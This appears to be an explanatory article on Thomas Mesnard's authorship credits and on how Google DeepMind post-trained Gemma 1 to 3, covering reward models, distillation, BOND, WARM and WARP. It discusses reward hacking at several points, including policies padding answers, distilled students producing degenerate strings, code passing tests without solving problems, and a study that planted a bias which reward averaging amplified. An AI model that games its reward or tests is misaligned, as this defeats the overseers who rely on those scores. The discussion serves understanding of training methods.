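# Thomas Mesnard and the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 technical reports

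## Mesnard's place in the Gemma team and the first Gemma recipe

Gemma is a family of language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models are open-weight, which means Google publishes their trained parameters. Anyone can run or retrain them, and a release cannot be undone. The first generation came out in February 2024 in two small sizes. Gemma 2 followed later that year, Gemma 3 in 2025 and Gemma 4 in 2026. Each generation has a technical report that describes, in varying detail, how the team trained the models and tested them for harmful behaviour. Thomas Mesnard is a core contributor to the first three generations.

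### The author lists

Mesnard is listed first in the Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024), among about a dozen "core contributors", as the Gemma reports call the people at the top of their author lists. The paper's public listing (Mesnard, 2024) names Thomas Mesnard and 106 others, so any citation style that shortens an author list to its first name credits a large team's work to Mesnard.

*Gemma 2* (2024) lists Mesnard seventh among its core contributors, of whom only the first four are marked as contributing equally. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Mesnard eleventh of 16 co-first authors. The much longer lists in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) do not include Mesnard.

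Lists like these show that someone worked on a model and that the team considered the work central. They don't show who designed the reward model or chose the training data, because none of the reports divides credit by task. A name's position is also weak evidence. The Gemma 3 report gives its 16 co-first authors the same mark, so eleventh place among them means little, and the move from first to seventh could reflect a change of duties or just a different way of ordering names. The lists also don't explain why a name is missing.

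Each of the first three Gemma reports lists Armand Joulin as a lead. Robert Dadashi, third on the original list of core contributors, is a technical lead for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Léonard Hussenot joins the technical leads for Gemma 3. On their own web pages, Dadashi and Hussenot both say they lead Gemma's post-training, the later part of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Mesnard has no such title in any of the three reports. The *Thomas Mesnard* page on the website of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, adds only that Mesnard is an alumnus and a co-author of the Gemma 3 report. The methods below are therefore best attributed to the team.

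### Pre-training and imitation

Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The first Gemma models were trained on mostly English text from web documents, mathematics and code. The larger model, which Google labels 7B although it has about 8.5 billion parameters, was trained on 6 trillion tokens. *Gemma* gives 2 trillion tokens for the smaller 2B model, but *Gemma 2* gives 3 trillion for the same model, which slightly affects comparisons between the two generations.

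Before training, the team used hand-written rules and classifier models to filter harmful or low-quality material out of this text. It also removed certain personal information and any text from the benchmarks it planned to use for testing. Towards the end of the run, it raised the share of relevant, high-quality text. Nathan Lambert, an alignment researcher who writes about training methods, doubted in *Google ships it* (2024) that this last step does much for the finished assistant. He cited experience at his own group and at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, where such late additions mainly raised the raw model's benchmark scores.

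A raw model of this kind continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The Gemma team used only English text, with some answers from people and some from other language models. It filtered the machine-written examples to remove personal information, toxic or unsafe content, duplicates, and statements in which a model misidentifies itself. It kept some examples that encourage hedging, refusing, and attributing claims to material in the prompt. According to the team, these improved several measures of factual accuracy without reducing performance on other measures.

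The choice of SFT data is where AI judges come in. To decide between candidate mixtures of examples, the team ran the following comparison:

1. Take a set of prompts that played no part in training.
2. Generate one answer with the model under test and another with a baseline model.
3. Shuffle the two answers, so that their order gives nothing away.
4. Ask a larger and more capable model which answer it prefers.

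Separate prompt sets targeted instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. Some judges reasoned step by step before deciding, and some used rubrics (lists of marking criteria) or "constitutions" (written principles of the kind Anthropic introduced for training its own models). These methods were meant to align the judges' verdicts with human preferences.

The procedure is sensible, since a human study of every candidate mixture would take far too long. It is harder to tell how well it worked, because the team published neither the rubrics nor the constitutions and gave no figure for how often the judges' ratings matched people's. If a judge gave higher scores to long, confident answers, for example, the team would have selected data that trained Gemma to write them.

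### The reward model

Learning by imitation is limited because the model trains only on answers that somebody has already written. People also often find it easier to recognise a better answer than to write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters therefore compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. They then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce answers that score highly.

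Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The Gemma team used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In close to the notation of the blog tutorial *Try RLHF with Gemma3*, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

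If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference affects the prediction, so a reward score has no meaning on its own.

Training fits the reward model to the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over all the pairs, which tends to raise winners' scores and lower losers' scores.

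The formula also requires the reward model's predictions to be consistent in a way that human preferences may not be. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. Raters can violate this, and may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

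Mesnard co-wrote a 2023 paper on this limitation, "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which replaces the single score with a model of which of two answers people prefer. Mesnard also co-wrote the RLAIF paper of the same year, in which a language model labels the preference pairs instead of human raters. The reference lists of the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports include neither paper, though the Gemma 3 list includes *PaliGemma 2*, which Mesnard co-wrote, on models that handle images as well as text. The first Gemma recipe used the more conventional method, in which people labelled the preference pairs and each answer got one score.

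### Reinforcement learning

The team then used the reward model to train the policy, starting from the SFT model, on a set of high-quality prompts. *Gemma* describes the algorithm as a variant of REINFORCE, a method from 1992. In the basic version, the policy writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. If the score is above some baseline, such as the average for recent answers, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that answer more likely. If the score is below the baseline, it makes the answer less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on how far the score is from the baseline. The process then repeats with new answers.

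The day after the February release, Lambert took this as confirmation of a rumour that Google used REINFORCE for RLHF. Many other groups at the time used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later algorithm with an added mechanism to stop any single update from changing the policy too much. REINFORCE lacks this mechanism and is easier to implement, but it is known to be noisy, because a few lucky or unlucky samples can send an update in the wrong direction. Lambert pointed out that averaging over very large batches of answers reduces the noise, and that Google has the computing power to do this. He also thought that fine-tuning a language model, which starts out competent, is easier than the robot-control tasks that made researchers wary of REINFORCE.

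One safeguard limits how far the policy can drift. The team added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, a measure of how much the policy's output probabilities have moved away from those of the SFT model. In its usual form the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, SFT model),

where β sets the price of drifting. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to give a certain answer. That answer then carries a charge of β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, and is worth giving only if its reward makes up for the charge. The team did not publish its value of β.

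The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, which means raising the reward score without producing answers that people find better. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it misjudges some kinds of answers, and reinforcement learning is very effective at finding those errors. If raters tended to choose longer answers because those happened to be more thorough, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself, and the policy will learn to pad its answers.

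The KL term discourages this but doesn't distinguish hacked answers from good ones, so the team again used an AI judge. This automatic rater, a high-capacity model, compared the policy's answers side by side with those of baseline models, and the team used the results to tune its training settings and catch reward hacking. If a policy's reward keeps climbing while the rater's verdicts stay flat or get worse, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. The protection is partial because, if the rater and the reward model share a bias, both will score the same bad habit highly. Choosing training settings by the rater's verdicts also tunes those settings to the rater's preferences.

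Lambert instead read the sentence about the high-capacity model as a sign that Google was using a reward model larger than the policy. *Gemma* describes that model as a rater, and the size of the first reward model is not public. The team did report a reward model much larger than the policy, but only for Gemma 2.

### How good the result was, and what changed in Gemma 1.1

For the original release, the team asked human raters to compare Gemma's answers with those of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. On about 1,000 prompts covering creative writing, coding and instruction following, the raters preferred the 7B Gemma model in 42.5% of comparisons and Mistral's in 39.1%, and called the rest ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives Gemma a win rate of 51.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.6% to 53.8%, which includes 50%, so the difference is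 not statistically significant. The 2B Gemma model had a win rate of 41.6% against the same, much larger Mistral model.

These numbers reflect the combined effect of everything that went into the models, including the pre-training data, so they are weak evidence about RLHF in particular. The team wrote that SFT and RLHF were both important for its automatic and human evaluations, which is plausible, but it published no scores for a Gemma model with SFT but without RLHF, so readers can't check how much each contributed.

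The recipe changed within weeks. In April 2024 Google released Gemma 1.1, which updated the instruction-following models, along with a revised report. The revision no longer names REINFORCE and describes the reinforcement learning algorithm only as "novel". Google's *Gemma Model Card* for the updated 2B model credits "a novel RLHF method" with substantial gains in quality, coding, factuality, instruction following and multi-turn conversation. The update also fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations and stopped the models from always starting their replies with "Sure,". Preference training can amplify such habits, though this one could equally have come from the SFT examples.

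The public record is clearer about the algorithm behind the original Gemma release than about the one that replaced it in Gemma 1.1. This gap matters because the team reports using "a similar RLHF algorithm as Gemma 1.1" for Gemma 2, with a different reward model.

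## Gemma 2: a teacher model, a larger reward model and averaged weights

The new reward model was one of several changes in Gemma 2. The change the team tested most directly was the use of distillation in pre-training, which means training a smaller model (the student) to match the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Small models had been improving mainly because developers trained them on more text, but the returns were falling. According to *Gemma 2*, the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1–2%. The team used distillation to try to get more out of each token.

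Gemma 2 came in three sizes. The team distilled the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, and trained the 27B model from scratch on 13 trillion by ordinary next-token prediction. The team did not name the teacher, but a passing mention of "our target distillation from 27B to 9B" suggests that the 27B model was the teacher for the 9B one.

### Distillation in pre-training

In ordinary pre-training, the penalty at each position is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In distillation, the teacher processes the same text and gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which for Gemma 2 has about 256,000 entries. The student's penalty is then

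−Σ P_T(x | c) × log P_S(x | c),

where c is the text so far, P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sum runs over every candidate next token x.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", the only candidates are "tea", "coffee" and "soup", and the training text continues with "coffee".

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
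|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| soup | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The last two columns show how hard one training step pushes the student's raw score for each token up or down. With either method, the push is the target probability minus the student's current probability. Ordinary training sets the target to 1 for "coffee" and 0 for everything else, so it pushes "tea" down hard even though "tea" is the most likely word. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as targets, so it raises "tea" and "coffee" slightly and lowers "soup".

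The ordinary penalty here is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The distillation penalty is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.20, or about 1.02. Its minimum is about 0.90, which it reaches when the student matches the teacher exactly.

Over thousands of sentences about cups, ordinary training would also learn sensible proportions. But most long passages occur only once in the training data, so the model gets only one noisy example of what could follow each. The teacher estimates how likely each continuation is, though the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

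To measure the benefit of distillation, the team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens both from scratch and with a 7B teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three unnamed benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled. The team also tested smaller students with a 7B teacher, this time measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better.

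| Student size | From scratch | Distilled from 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400M model matched a model two and a half times its size that was trained from scratch. The gain from distillation also persisted with larger student models, although these figures are rounded and have no error bars.

This is the best evidence in the report for any part of the recipe, since each comparison changes only the training method. However, the comparisons use equal numbers of tokens and leave out the computing power needed to train and run the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) included that computing power in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters at Apple and found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has another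 use, and if the student's training stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training does at least as well. They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because its probabilities become too hard for a small model to match.

Gemma 2 probably met the condition about the teacher, since Google wanted to release a 27B model anyway. The threshold is harder to judge. The final 2B model was trained on four times as many tokens as the one in the ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a recipe to measure its effect), so distillation may have helped it less. The team published no comparison with a model trained from scratch on that many tokens.

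The Gemma 2 report compared the new 2B model with the first Gemma 2B, which had trained on at least as many tokens. The average over 17 benchmarks rose from 44.2 to 48.7, although the score on one coding test, HumanEval, fell from 22.0 to 20.1. The team wrote that this "confirms" the value of distillation. The comparison is weaker evidence than the ablation, because the architecture also changed, and that can affect scores too. In a separate test, making a 9B model deeper and narrower raised its average on four benchmarks from 50.8 to 52.0.

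### Answers from a larger model

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on English prompts and answers. A larger model wrote most of the answers for Gemma 2, whereas both people and models had written them for the first Gemma. Gemma 2's knowledge, style and refusal behavior therefore came largely from another model.

Some of the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. The team used only the prompts, not the chatbots' answers, and didn't explain why. A likely reason is that the answers varied in quality and the team had a stronger model to write new ones. Real prompts are useful because they resemble what users ask. They may also resemble the questions on Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS voting site where the team reported ratings for Gemma 2.

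During SFT, the student predicts each token of an answer that a stronger model wrote, so the text before that token is nearly always good. In use, the student continues its own text, which may already contain a mistake. Its training included few examples of continuing from a mistake, so one error makes the next more likely, and errors can build up over a long answer. Better training answers can't fix this problem, which researchers call exposure bias.

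On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by training the student on its own answers, and the team used it alongside SFT. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out the method. Four of the paper's seven authors later became core contributors to Gemma 2. It works like this:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. At every position in that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
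3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student tends to write "7 × 8 = 54". A fixed set of good solutions may never contain that line. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities will favour "56" where the student wrote "54", which corrects the student's own mistake. At later positions, they show how a better model would continue after the error. The feedback is also much more detailed than in RLHF, where the reward model gives one score to the whole answer.

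Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on T5, an older family of Google models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. It improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school arithmetic. For summarisation, a student trained on 5% of the articles, without any human-written summaries, beat one trained by standard distillation on the full set with summaries. The student has to write passable answers before the teacher's feedback is useful, so the researchers started from models that had already been through SFT.

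In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured the build-up of errors directly. Using a 125-million-parameter student and a teacher 12 times larger, they found that with standard methods the extra error kept growing as answers got longer. With their on-policy method, this error was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

They also reversed the direction of the KL divergence between the student and the teacher. The usual direction heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to text that the teacher gives a high probability. A small student trained to cover everything the teacher might write ends up giving some probability to text the teacher would almost never write. The reverse direction heavily penalizes the student for writing text that is unlikely under the teacher, so the student concentrates on fewer answers that it can produce well. Agarwal and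 colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task, and that this concentration makes answers less varied.

On-policy distillation has its own version of reward hacking. Without safeguards, the students in *MiniLLM* learned to write repetitive, very short or meaningless strings that had high probability under the teacher. The researchers countered this by mixing some of the teacher's tokens into the students' answers and correcting for length. Without the length correction, a score for overlap with reference answers fell from 24.6 to 14.7.

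The *Gemma 2* report cites both papers but does not give the direction of the KL divergence, the number of prompts or any safeguards. The evidence from small, older models does not establish how much the method helped a 9B or 27B model. Two years later, researchers were still studying when the method helps and when it does harm, as Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues did in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

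### The larger reward model

The team then applied RLHF, using the same prompts as for SFT and a reward model trained on English preference data. This reward model was "an order of magnitude larger than the policy", so the one used for the 9B model would have had roughly 90 billion parameters. The report does not specify whether all three sizes shared one reward model.

The team did not explain the reward model's size or publish a comparison with a smaller one. The usual argument is that a larger reward model leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. It should be better at detecting a false step in a fluent proof, for example. The extra compute is needed only during training, and the model that users run stays small.

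A larger reward model probably helps less with errors that start with the raters, since it may learn their biases more accurately. A very large reward model is also harder to check. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) used the largest reward model available to them in *WARP*, a related Google DeepMind experiment, and noted that this left no stronger one to serve as an independent control.

The team also aimed the new reward model more at conversations of several turns. A reply can look fine by itself and still ignore a limit the user set three messages earlier. To penalise that, a reward model needs to process the whole conversation and to have learned from comparisons in which such lapses counted against a reply. The team did not describe how it collected these comparisons.

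### Averaging the weights

The last step was to combine several trained models into one by averaging their parameters, also called weights. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, it becomes 0.3 in the merged model. Although neither model is trained to be merged, averaging works well in practice when both started from the same pre-trained weights, because fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models.

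*Gemma 2* cites *WARP*, short for "weight averaged rewarded policies", for this step. WARP tries to improve the trade-off between a high reward and a small KL divergence from the SFT model. Ramé and colleagues showed both sides of that trade-off with the first Gemma 7B. When they removed the KL penalty, the reward shot up, largely through reward hacking, and the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 training steps. With a strong penalty, the reward soon stopped rising. WARP then has three steps:

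1. Train several policies separately by reinforcement learning. For each one, measure the KL penalty against a slow-moving average of that policy's own past weights, and not against the fixed SFT model. At each training step, the average moves 1% of the way towards the current policy, so the limit on drifting gradually loosens.
2. Merge the policies. The changes that training makes to two policies are nearly at right angles to each other, so a plain average would lie only about 0.71 times as far from the starting point as either policy. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which combines the directions of the changes and keeps their full length. This gives a higher reward than either policy alone, at a slightly higher KL divergence.
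3. Move the merged model part of the way back towards the starting point, typically keeping 30% of the change. This gives up some reward, but reduces the KL divergence by proportionally more.

The result can serve as the starting point for another round. Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two policies in each, and compared the models side by side with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open-weight model from Mistral. On their scale, 0.5 means "slightly better" and 1 means "better". Gemma 1.1 7B scored 0.08. A policy trained with the moving average but without merging scored 0.07, one round of WARP scored 0.13, and three rounds scored 0.18. Further rounds did not help. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 66.8% after three rounds, against 55.6% for Gemma 1.1.

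The unmerged policy is the most useful baseline because it isolates the effect of merging better than Gemma 1.1 does. The merged model improves on it modestly, but three rounds of two policies also took far more computing power than a single run.

It is unclear how much of WARP went into Gemma 2. In one passage, the team says it averaged models from runs with different hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), whereas the policies in WARP's main experiments differed only in the order of their prompts. In another, it says it averaged the models obtained "after each phase", which resembles WARP's third step if it means averaging the SFT model with the RLHF model. Both descriptions could be true, and neither mentions WARP's moving average, spherical interpolation or repeated rounds. Eight of WARP's ten authors are among Gemma 2's core contributors and technical leads, so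 the team knew how to use the full method.

### What people thought of the result

The team had human raters test the finished models and compared the results with Gemma 1.1 7B. To test conversation, raters followed 500 scenarios not used in training, such as brainstorming, making a plan or learning about something new. They wrote an average of 8.4 messages per conversation and then gave scores from 1 to 5. To test instruction following, the team used separate single-turn prompts and counted how often a model followed every instruction.

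| Model | User satisfaction | Goal achievement | All instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 3.32 | 3.36 | 24.3% ± 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.64 | 3.88 | 26.5% ± 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.04 | 4.08 | 34.1% ± 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.20 | 4.24 | 37.7% ± 2.3% |

Google has since replaced these models twice, so the scores are now useful only for showing how much the models improved in 2024, which was a lot. Raters were more satisfied with the new 2B model than with the old 7B one, though the 2B model's lead in instruction following is within the margins of error. The 9B and 27B models were clearly ahead on both tests, but the 27B model still failed to follow at least one instruction in more than 60% of the prompts.

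The multi-turn reward model may not explain the better conversations, since single-turn instruction following improved too and nearly everything else had changed between the two generations. The pre-trained models were better, with the 9B model averaging 64.9 over 17 benchmarks before any post-training, against 57.9 for the first Gemma 7B on the same benchmarks.

The team compared its pre-trained models with the finished assistants. For the 9B model, post-training raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.3 to 72.3, and the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 52.4 to 59.2. The team suspected that the assistants were simply better at interpreting the format of the questions. This comparison covers all of post-training at once. No ablation isolates SFT on the teacher's answers, on-policy distillation, the larger reward model or the averaging, so the gains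 in human ratings can't be attributed to any one of them. Separating their effects would have taken several more training runs from the same pre-trained model, each leaving out one step.

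## Gemma 3: several kinds of reward and a new reinforcement learning method

Gemma 3 came out in March 2025 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. All but the smallest can process images as well as text. The team again combined distillation, reinforcement learning and weight averaging, but added rewards based on whether an answer is correct.

### Distillation at every size

This time the team distilled every size, including the largest. It used 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does not identify the teacher model. The 27B model's teacher was presumably larger than 27B and therefore not one of the published Gemma models.

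Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, and handling a teacher probability for each of them at trillions of positions would take a great deal of memory and computation. The team instead sampled 256 tokens at each position, favouring those with higher teacher probabilities. It set the probability of every other token to zero and rescaled the remaining 256 probabilities to sum to 1. This cuts the amount of data about a thousandfold. It probably does little harm to the student's training, because most of the omitted tokens had very low teacher probabilities.

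Like Busbridge and colleagues, the team noted that small models often learn better from smaller teachers. It suspected that the experiments behind this finding favoured weak teachers, whose less precise probabilities can keep a student from fitting its data too closely. To check, it trained a student with teachers of two sizes and found that the small teacher was better in short runs and the large one in longer runs. The team did not give the sizes of the student or the teachers, so it is hard to apply the crossover point to other models.

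The team also released compressed versions of each model, which store parameters in fewer bits. It used distillation again here, training these versions for about 5,000 steps to match the probabilities of the uncompressed model. The most compact 27B version takes up 14.1 GB instead of 54 GB.

### BOND: learning to give the best of several answers

Post-training started with distillation from a large instruction-following teacher. The team then used reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP, three Google DeepMind methods. They had already cited WARP, a method for merging policies, for Gemma 2. The team did not describe the improvements, so the original papers are the best available guide.

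BOND starts from best-of-N sampling, which improves a model's answers without training it. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Generating each reply this way takes N times as much computation. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to write, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-N sampling would have picked.

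They first worked out how best-of-N sampling changes the probability of each answer. Let p be the chance that a random answer from the original model scores lower than answer y. For y to win, the other N − 1 answers must all score lower, which happens with probability p^(N−1), and y could be any of the N draws. If ties are rare,

P(y is the best of N) = P(y) × N × p^(N−1).

With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile of reward becomes about 2.9 times as likely (4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9), a median answer becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5), and an answer at the 10th percentile becomes 250 times less likely. No answer can become more than four times as likely, so the method does more to remove bad answers than to promote the best ones.

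The formula uses only an answer's rank, so an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model to get an extremely high score gains no more than any other top-ranked answer. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this makes BOND more robust to reward hacking. The effect may be limited, because such an answer still ranks first and the policy learns to write it.

N also takes over the job of β, the price of drifting in ordinary RLHF. Best-of-N sampling gives the same result as RLHF with log p as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1), so a larger N allows more drift. A large N is expensive to sample, but there is a shortcut. If two answers are each already the best of two, the better of them is the best of four, and another round gives the best of eight. The practical version of the method, J-BOND, therefore only ever compares pairs. It keeps a slow-moving copy of the policy, called the anchor, and repeats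 these steps:

1. The policy writes one answer to a prompt, and the anchor writes two.
2. The reward model scores all three.
3. Training makes the policy more likely to write the better of the anchor's two answers.
4. If the policy's own answer scored below both of the anchor's, training makes that answer less likely.
5. The anchor's weights move slightly towards the policy's (2% of the way in the main test), which raises the standard for the next comparison.

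Step 3 corresponds to one direction of the KL divergence, which favours variety, and step 4 to the other, which favours concentration. In a summarisation test, an equal mix of the two brought the policy close to the best-of-N distribution as measured in both directions.

Sessa and colleagues then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on the first Gemma 7B. REINFORCE's results depended heavily on β, and J-BOND earned more reward for the same amount of drift at all four values they tried. But the reward came from the same model the policies were trained against, so a policy that had learned to hack that model would also have scored well. The comparison shows that J-BOND is an efficient optimiser, but not that people prefer its answers.

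The paper also identifies J-BOND as the algorithm behind Gemma 1.1, a detail missing from the Gemma reports. Gemma 2 used a similar algorithm, so the team had probably been using some form of BOND for almost a year before Gemma 3.

### WARM: averaging the reward models

The team used weight-averaged reward models for the part of the reward based on human preferences. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pre-trained model, using the same comparisons but varying the data order, training settings and starting checkpoint. They then averaged the parameters into a single reward model. This works, as it does for policies, because the models share their pre-training.

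Averaging helps because preference data are noisy. Ramé and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project in which labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. A reward model memorises some of this noise, and what it memorises varies between training runs. A policy trained against one reward model can exploit that model's mistakes, but averaging several models greatly weakens any mistake that only one of them makes.

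In a simplified mathematical model, if each run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the models' weights gives that feature strength p², while averaging their scores gives it strength p. A quirk that a fifth of the runs learn would have a strength of 0.04 instead of 0.2, but a feature that every run learns would keep its full strength. The researchers checked this by flipping 25% of the training labels. Averaging weights reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than averaging scores did, and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

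In the main experiment, the researchers trained policies to write summaries, using preference labels from a large language model, as in the RLAIF paper that Mesnard had co-written. To track reward hacking, they scored the policies with a separate, larger reward model that was not used in training. These scores rose at first, then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model it was trained with. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, although averaging ten gave no higher peak than averaging six. A policy trained with six averaged models beat one trained with the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons.

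That is a large effect, but the judge was the same AI labeller that had supplied the training preferences. The result shows that averaging recovers a labeller's preferences more faithfully, whatever those preferences are. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the reward models share. For example, Ramé and colleagues point out that if every reward model favours long summaries, the average will too.

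In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested an extreme case by deliberately training a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". An AI judge picked those answers for their quality, and every reward model trained on the results learned to favour the word as well. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning with WARM, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from about 19% to 100%. Two other methods designed to resist reward hacking kept the share to 59% and 67%, but improved the answers much less. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link between quality and an unwanted habit arises in ordinary training. If it does, averaging reward models is unlikely to help, because they will all learn the link from the data.

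### Three sources of reward

The Gemma 3 Technical Report lists human preferences as one of three sources of reward. Raters can judge responses to almost any prompt, including requests for advice or a poem, which have no correct answer to look up. But they may miss a false step in a proof or an invented fact, so a persuasive wrong answer can earn a high score.

The second source was feedback from running code. A program fails if it crashes or gives the wrong output, even if its author explains it well. But this feedback is only as thorough as the tests. A program can pass them while being insecure or hard to maintain, or by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem.

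For mathematics, the team compared the model's answers with known correct ones, as DeepSeek and others had recently done. This method is harder to exploit than a reward model and requires no raters once the problem set exists. But it fully rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, and it doesn't work for most proofs or for questions nobody has answered yet.

Checked rewards suit best-of-N methods well. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 20% of attempts. The best of four attempts will be correct 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time, so a policy that learns to match best-of-four sampling nearly triples its success rate. If the policy never solves the problem, every attempt scores zero and there is nothing to learn from. Distillation from a strong teacher may help, since the policy should then begin reinforcement learning with fewer problems it never solves.

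The team did not publish how it weighted or combined the three sources, or how many coding and mathematics problems it used. It also used rewards to reduce harmful answers.

### Where the scores rose

The following scores are for the 27B models. "Before" and "after" refer to post-training.

| Test | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems), before | 42.1 | 50.0 |
| MATH, after | 55.6 | 89.0 |
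| HumanEval (short programming tasks), before | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval, after | 51.8 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming problems), after | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), after | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions), after | 91.1 | 90.4 |

On MATH, the new raw model scored only 7.9 points higher than the old one, but the new assistant scored 33.4 points higher than its predecessor. The new post-training probably explains much of the assistant's gain, because the raw models should have differed more if better pre-training explained most of it.

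The MATH scores can't prove this, because the team tested the two stages differently. It gave the raw models four worked examples and had them reason step by step, but gave the assistants only the question. The four-example format may have understated the new raw model's ability. HumanEval allows a cleaner comparison, since the team gave no examples at either stage. On that test, the new raw model scored slightly lower than the old one, and the new assistant scored 36 points higher than the old assistant.

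Post-training may still have relied on something the model learned in pre-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight models on a much simpler task, judging whether statements such as negations are true. Before post-training, simple classifiers could read the right answer almost perfectly from every model's internal states, yet several of the models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. If Gemma 3's mathematics worked similarly, its scores before post-training would understate what pre-training contributed.

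The scores also don't show which part of post-training helped. Mathematics and coding are the subjects with checked rewards, so those rewards may have contributed. But a large teacher model could also have passed on its skill in both subjects, and the team published no version of Gemma 3 trained without the checked rewards or without the teacher.

The gains were uneven. The 0.8-point rise on SimpleQA suggests the new recipe added very little factual knowledge, which is unsurprising for a model of the same size. The slight fall on IFEval doesn't fit well with the team's claim of better instruction following, although smaller Gemma 3 models did improve on that test. The LiveCodeBench score rose by about 10 points. Another table in the report gives 29.0 and 39.0 for the same two models, so the size of the improvement is more reliable than either score.

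Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data. The team removed the ones it could find and warned that others might remain. The best evidence that leaks don't account for the higher scores comes from HiddenMath, a set of problems that Google keeps unpublished. The score there rose from 14.8 to 60.3, and leaked questions are unlikely to explain a gain that large.

### The Arena ratings and the dispute over them

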